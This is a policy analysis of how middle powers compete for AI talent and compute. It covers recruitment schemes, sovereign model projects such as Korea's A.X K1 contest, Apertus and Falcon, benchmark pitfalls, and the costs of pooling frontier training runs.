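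This comparison is too harsh on the laboratory because OpenAI uses much of its compute to serve customers and employs researchers who did not work on GPT-5. If a quarter of OpenAI's compute goes to research and 2,000 researchers share that quarter, each has about 210 H100-equivalents. The European laboratory could offer the same to about 54 people, or to about 135 with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips.

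However, the laboratory will not start work until the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, by then it will be six to eight times what it was at the end of 2025. A team of a few dozen people could still have enough compute for serious experiments. A laboratory that hires several hundred, perhaps to give every member state its share of posts, could not offer them anything close to the compute that a leading developer offers its researchers.

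The same gap exists between countries. Dividing the October 2025 chip counts that Abecassis and colleagues use by Stanford HAI's counts of authors gives 4.9 H100-equivalents per author in the United States and 0.5 in the other G7 countries. The chip counts come from a small sample, so both figures are far too low, but the ratio of more than nine to one is probably about right.

### The claim that 87 of the top 100 have ties elsewhere

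Abecassis and colleagues, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, are more hopeful about recruitment. They argue for a joint programme of middle powers, and write that 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They infer that such a programme might "call home" a large proportion of leading researchers, or even a majority.

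According to a note in their memo, they made the count on 25 October 2025 by taking the 100 most-cited researchers on Google Scholar with the label "machine learning" and looking up where each came from and worked. Researchers choose their own labels, so the list leaves out anyone who chose "deep learning" instead, as well as anyone without a profile. The citation totals cover a whole career and can include papers on other subjects.

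The bigger problem is that the 87 include anyone who comes from or works in a country other than the United States and China. A researcher born in France who has worked in California for thirty years counts, and so does an American who works in Toronto. The other 13 both come from and work in the United States or China. The memo does not give separate figures for origin and workplace. If 60 of the 87 work in the United States, the same rule would show that 73 of the 100 have ties to the United States or China. In Oxford DPIR's *Ben Harack contributes to proposal for multinational AI project*, one co-author later shortened the claim to say that more than 80% of top researchers "hail from" countries other than these two. That version leaves out the people who only work in those countries, so it is stronger than the count supports.

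Applying the same rule to the NeurIPS data gives a much lower figure. About 38% of the 2025 authors took their first degree outside the United States and China, and 31% worked outside them. The total would be 69% if no author were in both groups, but many surely are, so the true figure is probably between 40% and 55%. The famous researchers at the top of Google Scholar are older and more Western than the people now writing papers.

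Origin is also a weak guide to who would move. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three to other countries. Those who stayed did so through visa delays, suspicions of espionage and the rapid growth of China's AI industry. If the 87 middle-power researchers on the Google Scholar list (the matching number is a coincidence) all worked in the United States and went home at the same rate, about nine would return in six years. That is well short of a majority, and most middle powers have less to offer them than China does.

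But a few returners can be enough. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars and released some of the best open-weight models. A joint programme needs perhaps twenty or thirty people who have recently worked on large training runs, rather than most of the famous names, and it cannot identify those people by citations or birthplace.

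The Chinese data also suggests that people are more willing to move early in their careers. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, the share who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. New graduates have to look for a job anyway, while senior researchers may have a family, a team and unvested shares to consider. Governments would probably get more from making good offers to people finishing doctorates than from appealing to famous emigrants.

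### What recruitment schemes have achieved

Most European schemes are open to academics in any field. In May 2025 the European Commission announced Choose Europe, a €500 million package for 2025–2027. The European Research Council, which awards large grants for basic research, also doubled the extra money available to grant holders who move to the EU, to €2 million. The Commission has since added €210 million to its Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships to attract researchers, according to Euronews' *Has Europe managed to attract researchers from the US?* (2026).

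Between the 2024 and 2026 calls, applications from researchers based in the United States rose from 60 to 169 for early-career ERC grants and from 23 to 114 for senior grants, according to Nature figures cited in AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Signal a Talent Exodus*. At a success rate of 10–15%, the 283 applications in the 2026 calls would bring about 30 to 40 people to Europe across all of science, and only some of them would work on AI.

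Britain's Global Talent Fund, announced in 2025, offers £54 million over five years to bring in 60 to 80 researchers and team members. A single $100 million signing bonus of the kind Altman described would cost more than the whole fund. The fund isn't competing for the same people as Meta, but it can still be worthwhile because a good professor trains many students. Britain had a net gain of about 60 AI researchers in 2025, the largest of any middle power in Stanford HAI's data, and private employers such as Google DeepMind in London probably account for much of it.

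Canada has been trying to attract AI researchers with public money for the longest time. Since 2017 its federal government has funded AI chairs, which give professors several years of secure research money at institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Stanford HAI's chart shows a strong net inflow to Canada around 2020, which fits the timing of the chairs. It also fits the timing of the first Trump administration's visa restrictions, so the inflow can't all be credited to the chairs. By 2025 more people were leaving Canada than arriving, even though the chairs were still in place. The government has since promised about C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers across all fields, but it's too early to see any results.

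South Korea introduced a K-Tech Pass in 2025 for experienced foreign engineers in AI, chips and other strategic industries. The pass makes residence easier to obtain and reduces income tax for up to ten years. The country lost slightly more AI researchers than it gained that year, but the scheme was only months old and could hardly have changed that.

The Gulf states have the best record of attracting AI researchers for their size. In 2025 the UAE and Saudi Arabia each had a net gain of about 1% of their existing researchers, compared with 0.2% in Britain. They offer long-term visas, no income tax on salaries and well-funded posts, for example at Abu Dhabi's university for AI. But 1% of about 3,000 people is only 30. Khan, in *UAE among top nations for AI adoption and talent amid investment boost*, calls the UAE a talent magnet, based mainly on AI use, job advertisements and investment. In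 2025 the Abu Dhabi university also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, where it can hire people who would not move to the Gulf.

China is the clearest case of a reversed flow of researchers, but even there the effect of public money is uncertain. Its Qiming Plan pays returning researchers more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, plus research grants and help with housing. Early-career researchers told The Economist they had moved back for the strong job market, interesting work and their families. The scheme probably made an already attractive move easier. Europe has similar grants but fewer jobs to attract researchers.

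Some European scientists and founders have drawn the same conclusion. The54's open letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (October 2026) asks EU leaders for flagship institutions for European talent, alongside more investment and simpler rules.

### Who loses the people that a programme hires

A new laboratory can fill all its posts without taking anyone from the leading developers. Suppose instead that it hires 200 researchers: 20 from leading developers, 40 who would otherwise have joined one, and 140 from local universities and start-ups. The leading developers then have 60 fewer people than they would have had, and the local institutions have lost 140. If the laboratory pays well above university salaries, those 140 are likely to include some of the best teachers, and the country then trains fewer doctoral students.

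The developers will also replace most of the 60. They have the money and more applicants than posts, many of them from the same universities. Their research headcount may hardly fall, though the replacements will be less experienced. Dilution therefore depends mostly on enlarging the pool of researchers, by training more people and keeping more of those who would otherwise have left research or gone abroad.

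Governments could better judge whether their programmes attract AI researchers by publishing each recruit's previous employer, what other offers the recruit had, and whether the recruit is still there after three years. The number of recruits alone is much weaker evidence, because a scheme that reports 80 new AI researchers may have moved 80 people from one university to another.

### Foreign developers' offices

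Many of Europe's most experienced AI researchers work for American companies without leaving Europe. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and still does much of its AI research there. Meta opened a research laboratory in Paris in 2015, and Google has long had a large research centre in Zurich. OpenAI opened an office in Zurich at the end of 2024 with three researchers it had hired from Google DeepMind, and Meta hired the same three a few months later. Switzerland has more AI authors and inventors per head than any other country in Stanford HAI's data, but experts there can move between leading developers without joining a European programme.

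These offices keep skills, salaries and taxes in the country and train future founders. Two of the three founders of Mistral came from Meta's Paris laboratory and the third from Google DeepMind. A public laboratory in Paris or London can recruit people from these offices without asking them to move, which is probably its best advantage over one in a city with no frontier office.

Until they leave, however, their knowledge belongs largely to their employers. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some British staff to non-compete clauses of up to a year, a long time in this field. The offices are also subject to American decisions such as the June 2026 directive, which applied to British employees in London as well as to customers.

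The companies are still expanding in Europe. OpenAI is adding 200 jobs and an applied AI laboratory in Dublin, bringing its planned hiring in Ireland to 450, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*. Applied work mostly means fitting existing models to customers' needs, so these jobs will probably give few people experience of training frontier models. OpenAI will still compete for engineers with Irish start-ups and any European programme.

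### When models do more of the research

Recruiting researchers may also matter less in future, because AI models already do part of their work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage may be off, but the increase over six months is large.

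Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that the company had seen no significant acceleration in its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute to them. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

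If models do most of the research, a laboratory's research capacity depends on how many copies it can run, and therefore on its computing power. If the joint European laboratory hires 100 researchers, the people credited on GPT-5 will outnumber them by about five to one, but OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 outnumber the laboratory's by about 150 to one. The more of the research models do, the closer the gap in research capacity comes to 150 to one, so a public programme could recruit very successfully and still fall further behind.

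The laboratory can rent the leading developers' models or run open-weight ones on its own chips, so it will share in some of these gains. But the developers use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, and sometimes never release them. A laboratory that relies on rented models for its research also pays its rivals and could suddenly lose access.

The people who remain may become more valuable, particularly those who can tell which problems are worth the compute. Evidence on how soon models will be able to make that judgement instead is mixed. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by human experts on eight research tasks. But in *TASTE*, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), the best model agreed with experts only 60% of the time when choosing the better of two safety proposals,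 compared with an estimated 77% for people.

For a government with a limited budget, this favours a small group with a lot of compute per person over a large group with little. Fifty experienced researchers sharing 11,400 chips could direct many AI agents and still run experiments of a useful size. Five hundred people sharing the same chips would have about 23 each, and many of them would be doing work that models can increasingly do more cheaply.

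## National model projects and their distance from the frontier

Most governments that fund a national AI model adapt one that someone else developed. Of roughly 63 model projects in the CNAS index, 21 were training a model from scratch by June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Another 25 disclose which open-weight model they built on, and 14 of those used Meta's Llama. In a separate commentary, CNAS puts the from-scratch share at about 40% rather than a third, possibly because it counts a few projects that both train from scratch and adapt existing models.

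Some national projects adapt a foreign model to local needs, others train a smaller model of their own, and a very few try to get near the frontier. South Korea has done the most to move from smaller models toward the frontier, and its experience shows that the gap between them is still large.

### Adapting a foreign model

Developers fine-tune a model by taking its published parameters and briefly continuing training on local text, such as laws, newspapers and conversations in the national language. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT all started from Llama. A fine-tuned model usually handles the local language better than the original but keeps most of the original's other abilities and limits, so its distance from the frontier depends mainly on how good the foreign model was.

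The next foreign release therefore matters to countries that fine-tune open models. Chavez (2026) reports in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* that Meta's AI chief considers the company's newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the main Chinese alternative, has also signalled a more closed approach. Neither company can withdraw parameters that a government has already downloaded, but a country that relies on fine-tuning could be left with an ageing base model and no better replacement.

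Governments had begun to use a wider range of base models before this. Only one project in the index used Qwen before 2025, but one more adopted it in each quarter of that year. Fourteen projects used Llama in January 2026, and that number had not risen by June. France's Mistral still has users, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish projects, but Chavez found no project built on it that was announced after February 2025.

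The most prominent Qwen-based model came from the United Arab Emirates, one of Washington's closest AI partners. In September 2025, only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released the country's flagship model, K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on China's Qwen 2.5. The university soon trained its own 70-billion-parameter base model, K2-V2, and built a new version of K2 Think on it.

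### Smaller models trained from scratch

A government that trains a model from scratch controls the data and the design, and does not have to wait for a foreign company's next release, but the resulting model is usually weaker. CNAS judges that all the from-scratch models in its index are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

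Switzerland's Apertus is a good example of what this approach can produce. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the larger version on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in a public supercomputer, and published the training data and code as well as the parameters. In the developers' general language tests, the larger version roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which was then 14 months old. Llama 3.1 70B was roughly comparable to the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so Apertus was probably about two and a half years behind the frontier at release.

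The Emirati Falcon models have moved away from the frontier. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it led Hugging Face's ranking of open models. The institute trained it on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. It has since concentrated on much smaller models, and the largest in its 2025 series had 34 billion parameters. Small models are cheap to run and can work on a phone or laptop. Specialising in them is reasonable for a small country, but it is a different goal from competing with OpenAI.

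India's Sarvam, by contrast, moved from adapting a foreign model to training its own. In May 2025 the start-up released a model adapted from one of Mistral's, and Indian critics asked why a national project needed a French base. By then it had won access to 4,096 H100s through the IndiaAI Mission, with a subsidy of about ₹1 billion, or less than $12 million. In February 2026 it presented two models trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters. According to Joshi, Sarvam's models are meant to cover all 22 of India's national languages, and rural patients can use them through WhatsApp to get medical advice and book appointments.

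OpenEuroLLM is the main Europe-wide model project. Twenty universities, companies and computing centres started it in February 2025 to build a family of open models covering all the EU's official languages and several others. It has a budget of €37.4 million over three years, a little over half of it from the EU, and gets computing time on EuroHPC's machines separately. The budget is about right for a research project with many partners, but South Korea plans to put nearly a hundred times as much public money into one frontier model.

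### The Korean contest

South Korea's science ministry launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project in June 2025 as an elimination contest. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the winners were to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading frontier models. Contestants had to train their own parameters instead of adapting a foreign model, and the state helped with chips and data.

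The ministry chose five teams, led by Naver's cloud arm, SK Telecom, LG's AI research institute, the start-up Upstage and the AI arm of the games company NC. In January 2026 it eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest score, and Naver Cloud, which had broken the originality rule by using a ready-made image-processing component from Qwen. Motif Technologies, a start-up, then took one of the vacant places through an extra selection round.

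The second evaluation, in August 2026, gave up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the opinions of ten outside experts and 25 for user ratings. The ministry at first named only the teams that advanced. *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (최, 안 and 서, 2026) reported that the ministry published the full scores after Motif, a team it had eliminated, asked for them and the other teams agreed.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
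|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif came last despite having the best benchmark results. Its model, Motif 3, scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, which the independent American company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. The ministry said this ranked tenth in the world and was the highest score for any model from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*). If so, every Swiss, Emirati, Indian and French model scored lower, including Mistral's.

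The user ratings decided the outcome, because Motif trailed SK Telecom by five points in them, more than its deficit in the total score. The raters were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). Officials defended the weighting by saying that the project was always supposed to produce models that people use, and that the teams had accepted the criteria in advance. That defence is fair if the aim is useful Korean AI, but it is harder to reconcile with the 95% target, for which the eliminated team had the strongest case.

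The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. The ministry will choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). By then the contest will have lasted over a year and a half. The ministry's own confidence in it has fallen. In August, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon asked whether an evaluation method from a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changes every three to six months. Officials now want a "moving target" for the last round, adjusting the criteria in consultation with the teams (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*).

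### How much compute A.X K1 needed

SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, is one of the few sovereign models with enough published detail to estimate its training compute in two ways.

A common rule for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D the number of training tokens. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again, which brings the total to six.

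A.X K1 uses only 33 billion of its 519 billion parameters for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each layer contains many small sub-networks, 192 of them in this case plus one that is always on, and a routing step sends each token to a few. With about 10 trillion tokens, the calculation is

C ≈ 6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

The 1.8 to 2.7 million H200 chip-hours that SK Telecom used provide a check. An H200 can perform about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at its rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, so the cluster could in theory have performed 1.3 to 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The run therefore achieved 10–16% of the chips' rated speed, which is somewhat low but believable, because some of the arithmetic needs higher precision and chips training a mixture-of-experts model spend a lot of time passing tokens to one another. The two estimates are consistent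 enough to rule out a tenfold error in either direction.

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is 250 times as many as A.X K1 required, and the largest training runs of 2026 have probably used far more. If Colossus 2 worked at the same efficiency as SK Telecom's cluster, it could repeat the A.X K1 run in less than two hours.

At €2 per chip-hour, SK Telecom's run would have cost about €4–5 million, although salaries, data and failed experiments would add a good deal to that. A middle power of almost any size can afford a model on this scale, but far fewer governments could do even a hundredth of what xAI does in a year.

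### A widening gap in compute

The same rule gives rough compute figures for other models whose developers have published the size and the amount of data. The last column is the compute used in the largest training run with a well-known estimate at the time, divided by the model's own compute. That run is GPT-4 for Falcon, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Grok 4 for the others.

| Model | Presented | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Frontier run as a multiple |
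|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 80 |
| K2-V2 (UAE) | December 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 100 |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | December 2025 | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 250 |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | February 2026 | about 10 billion | 12 trillion | about 7 × 10²³ | 700 |

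A model's total parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. A.X K1 has more than seven times as many parameters as the Swiss model Apertus, but training Apertus took about three times as many operations, because Apertus uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on more text.

Sovereign training runs have hardly grown in more than two years. Falcon 180B used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. The sovereign models of 2025 and 2026 used about as much compute as Falcon or less, while the largest frontier run grew about 25-fold. A.X K1 used slightly less compute than Google's April 2022 model PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. By compute alone, A.X K1 was therefore more than three and a half years behind.

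A.X K1 is closer to the leading models in ability than in training compute. Developers have found better training data and methods since 2022, and much of what they learned is public, so A.X K1 can do many things that PaLM, a 2022 model, could not. A small developer can also train on text written by stronger models. Latecomers therefore get much more ability from the same amount of compute than earlier developers did. But the leading developers also have these improvements, along with others they keep private, and they use far more compute.

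Korea's later models are larger. A.X K2, SK Telecom's entry for the August evaluation, has 688 billion parameters. For the final round, 1,000 B200s running for six months would give each team four to six times the compute used to train A.X K1, if the team put all of it into one model. That would be roughly 10²⁵ operations, about a fiftieth of what was used to train Grok 4.

### Mistral

Mistral has the best claim of any European company to be near the frontier, and most of its money comes from private investors. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, about 45 times OpenEuroLLM's entire budget, with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML as the largest investor. The French public investment bank Bpifrance also owns a stake, the French armed forces have a framework agreement to use its models, and French presidents and ministers promote it abroad.

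Mistral's training runs have still been modest by American standards. It trained Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s, only about twice as many GPUs as SK Telecom used for A.X K1. The model has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion for each token, so it looks rather similar in size to A.X K1. Mistral hasn't disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on, so the same calculation isn't possible.

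Mistral has an advantage over most public projects because customers pay for its models. This gives it a reason to keep improving them after the first release, and the revenue helps fund that work. A ministry that funds a model through a three-year grant has to find a new budget each time the model goes out of date. But a company can drop a language or a public service that loses money, and France has limited power to stop it.

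### Why scores mislead

The Korean results include an unusually clear example of how much scores depend on the choice of test. In the August evaluation, the same four models averaged 9.48 out of 25 points (38%) on the Artificial Analysis index and 13.05 out of 15 (87%) on a set of tests from a Korean state agency.

The Korean tests covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, the Korean language and following instructions. When all four models score close to the maximum, a much stronger model could score only slightly higher. A country could therefore reach "95% of the frontier" on such a test while remaining far behind on difficult work. The Artificial Analysis index leaves more room for stronger models to score higher. Motif 3 scored 47 on it, so it would meet the 95% target only if the best model in the world scored less than 50, which is unlikely with nine others ahead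 of it. The points imply that SK Telecom's A.X K2, the overall winner, scored only about 35.

Developers' own figures need even more care. SK Telecom reported that A.X K2 beat its predecessor, A.X K1, by an average of 32.2 percentage points on 14 benchmarks, and by about 84 points on tests of long texts and agent tasks (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). For a gain of 84 points to be possible, A.X K1 must have scored about 16 or less. It had probably never learned the tasks, so the gain is little evidence of how A.X K2 compares with other developers' models.

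Some scores are too high because the model was trained on the test questions. The developers of K2 Think said it matched much larger models in mathematics. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found some of the test problems in its training data. The published scores also relied on picking the best of several answers using another model, while competing models were scored on a single attempt. In the ETH researchers' comparison, K2 Think did no better than other models of its size.

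Even without such overlap, a team that knows which test will decide its funding can train for that test. In *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, Korean experts interviewed by 서 (2026) called this "benchmaxing" and recommended a wider, changing set of tests. One of them, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University, would use global indexes only as a pass mark or for 20–30% of the score. Otherwise, Lee argued, the national budget ends up optimised for a foreign leaderboard.

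Benchmarks can also make a sovereign model look worse than it is. Most tests in the global indexes are in English, and they increasingly measure programming and long agent tasks. A hospital that wants summaries of Korean medical notes does not need those skills. A model can do better at a specific task than a general ranking would predict. The Italian-speaking Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the model did this better than Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a newer kind of model with more total parameters.

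User ratings avoid some of these problems, but people who try a chatbot also judge its speed, layout and search tools, so a start-up with a good model and a plain interface can lose to a telecoms company with a polished app. One of the experts wanted evaluators to record exactly which model and system they tested so that others could repeat the test. Measures such as response time, cost per request and the error rate in a real office would probably be more useful for a public programme than a panel's impressions or a world ranking.

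### What the projects have produced besides rank

The strongest case for the smaller models is that they can serve languages and uses the leading developers neglect. Frontier models already handle Korean and Italian well, so the smaller models' advantage in those languages is shrinking and depends more on local data and private deployment. Their advantage is greater in languages with little text online. Sarvam's coverage of India's smaller national languages, and similar work elsewhere, could be worth far more to users than a few extra points on an international index.

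Openness is another achievement of these projects. In January 2026, 43 of the 50 language-model projects in the CNAS index had released their parameters or promised to, and 26 of those used permissive licences, according to Chavez. SK Telecom published A.X K1 under terms that let anyone use and modify it commercially. Apertus is more open still, since outsiders can inspect its training data and repeat the training. Most leading developers offer nothing comparable. A country can also base its own model on another country's open model, which may save its government some money.

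The projects also give local engineers experience with large training runs, which middle powers badly need. A Korean industry official quoted by Nam said a larger talent pool was one of the contest's benefits. At least four Korean teams have now built models that Epoch AI lists as notable, and Motif's engineers keep what they learned despite its elimination. But the same official had worried from the start that customers would take elimination as a sign of weak technology. If Motif loses contracts and its engineers leave for American companies, those companies will benefit from the experience the engineers gained in the contest.

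Adoption has been weaker. According to 서, Bae said in September that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models, and that the project should next aim for models that people in the field choose. A Korean company can download a Chinese model for free, so a national model has to be better for the job, easier to trust or part of a service the company already uses. Ko Byoung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, wants public agencies to become the first customers of Korean AI services instead of building chatbots themselves (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*). This would give start-ups a record to show other buyers. It would also test the government's models more reliably than a contest, provided that agencies remain free to reject a bad one.

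### Korea's second attempt

In October 2026 the government effectively conceded that the contest would not produce a frontier model. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that support of about 1,000 GPUs per company could not close the gap, and that companies and experts agreed on the need to concentrate resources (the full interview is in 안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The contest will continue with more emphasis on industry-specific models, and a separate programme will try to reach the frontier.

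The new programme is much larger. The state originally planned to invest 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, in exchange for equity. Of this, 3.9 trillion was for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion was for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and staff. Companies must also contribute, and an opposition member of parliament put their share at 11 trillion won.

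If each new GPU is equivalent to about eight H100s, the 10,000 would form a cluster equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. In three months, at the efficiency of the A.X K1 run, it could perform 1.3 to 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 65 to 95 times as many as A.X K1 used and about a third of the estimate for Grok 4. If the private 11 trillion won also went into chips at the same price, the cluster would be nearly four times as large and could exceed Grok 4's compute in one run. But nobody has yet committed the private money, and the programme is not due to start until March 2027, so even a quick success would come more than two years after Grok 4.

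Ryu called it unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies. The goal is a model close to the best Chinese ones, which Ryu thinks would be good enough for a great many uses. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months. A Korean model that met the goal would therefore still be months behind the frontier, but closer to it than any sovereign model in the table since Falcon.

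Concentrating the money is politically difficult. The ministry first considered giving the work to the contest's two finalists. Bae told parliament that it dropped this plan because giving two companies ten times as many GPUs looked like favouritism, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. The ministry chose an open call and equity instead of grants, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank will have to review the investment. By October the ministry had not decided whether to create a new company, who would lead it or whether to admit foreign investors. Ryu wants start-ups to have a fair chance, so Motif, which lost the earlier contest, could still lead the frontier programme.

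## Train, pool or buy access: the costs and the dispute

South Korea's new frontier programme will cost the state more than $3 billion, yet its target is below the performance of the best American models. Abecassis and colleagues argue that several countries should share such a cost. Their critics think most countries would do better to buy access to foreign models and keep a weaker model in reserve. Part of the dispute is about costs, which are easier to estimate than the rest.

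### The costs that countries can share

If n countries split the one-time training cost F equally, and country i uses uᵢ units of inference at a price p, its bill is

cost to country i = F/n + p × uᵢ

Pooling reduces F/n but leaves p × uᵢ roughly as it was.

Abecassis and colleagues project two fixed costs at the frontier:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5bn | $1.1bn | $2.8bn | $6.6bn |
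| Leading cluster | $3bn | $5.7bn | $10.8bn | $20.6bn |

The training-run figures start from an estimated $480 million for xAI's Grok 4, which covers hardware and electricity but not staff, and rise by a factor of 2.4 each year. The cluster figures start from the $3 billion cost of the hardware behind Grok 3 and rise by a factor of 1.9 each year. Adding the two rows would count some hardware twice, because the cost of a run already includes the part of the cluster's value that it uses up. According to the memo, the underlying methods are unreliable.

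The estimate for training runs may be somewhat high. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time, and in July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. But the database covers only some models, and the leading developers now publish little about their training, so a billion-dollar run could easily be missing.

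The estimate for clusters is much too low. Tech Jack Solutions cites an Epoch AI figure of $35 billion for the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic. This is six times the projection for 2026, though it includes buildings and power equipment, which the projection leaves out. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts servers at 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt site. At that share, New Carlisle's servers cost about $21 billion, the amount the memo projected for 2028. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* (2026). At $38 billion per gigawatt, which Epoch gives as typical, it would cost about $86 billion.

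### From one training run to a programme

A developer spends most of its research compute before the final training run starts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about 10% going on final runs for released models. The share was 12% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 23% at its rival MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. At those shares, the $6.6 billion run projected for 2028 would need $29–69 billion of research compute.

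A latecomer may be able to skip some experiments by copying what worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax also had help that a public laboratory could hardly use, since, according to Anthropic, it extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

Staff costs are also missing. A 2024 Epoch AI study found that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model. Coordination costs money too, because partners duplicate work, negotiate and choose sites for political reasons. Nobody has a good figure for that, so the table below adds an assumed 10% for five members and 20% for ten. Otherwise it uses the lowest-cost assumptions, which are MiniMax's share for final runs and 29% for staff.

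| Cost per member in 2028 | One country | Five countries | Ten countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run only | $6.6bn | $1.3bn | $0.7bn |
| All research compute | $29bn | $5.8bn | $2.9bn |
| Research compute and staff | $41bn | $8.2bn | $4.1bn |
| With coordination | $41bn | $9.1bn | $4.9bn |

Even with ten members, each would pay seven times a one-tenth share of the training run's cost. Equal shares are also unrealistic. If members paid in proportion to the size of their economies, Germany would pay well over $4.9 billion and Portugal far less.

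Each member must also pay for inference. If each has 20 million users who need $100 of compute per person a year, inference adds $2 billion a year to every member's bill, whether the group has one member or ten.

The group would also have to keep paying. Epoch AI has found that the size of the largest AI data centre doubles every seven months. If that continues, a cluster that matches the largest one when it opens will be less than a third the size of the largest one a year later, and about a tenth after two years. The partners could save money by training a frontier model only every second year, but their model would then be outdated much of the time.

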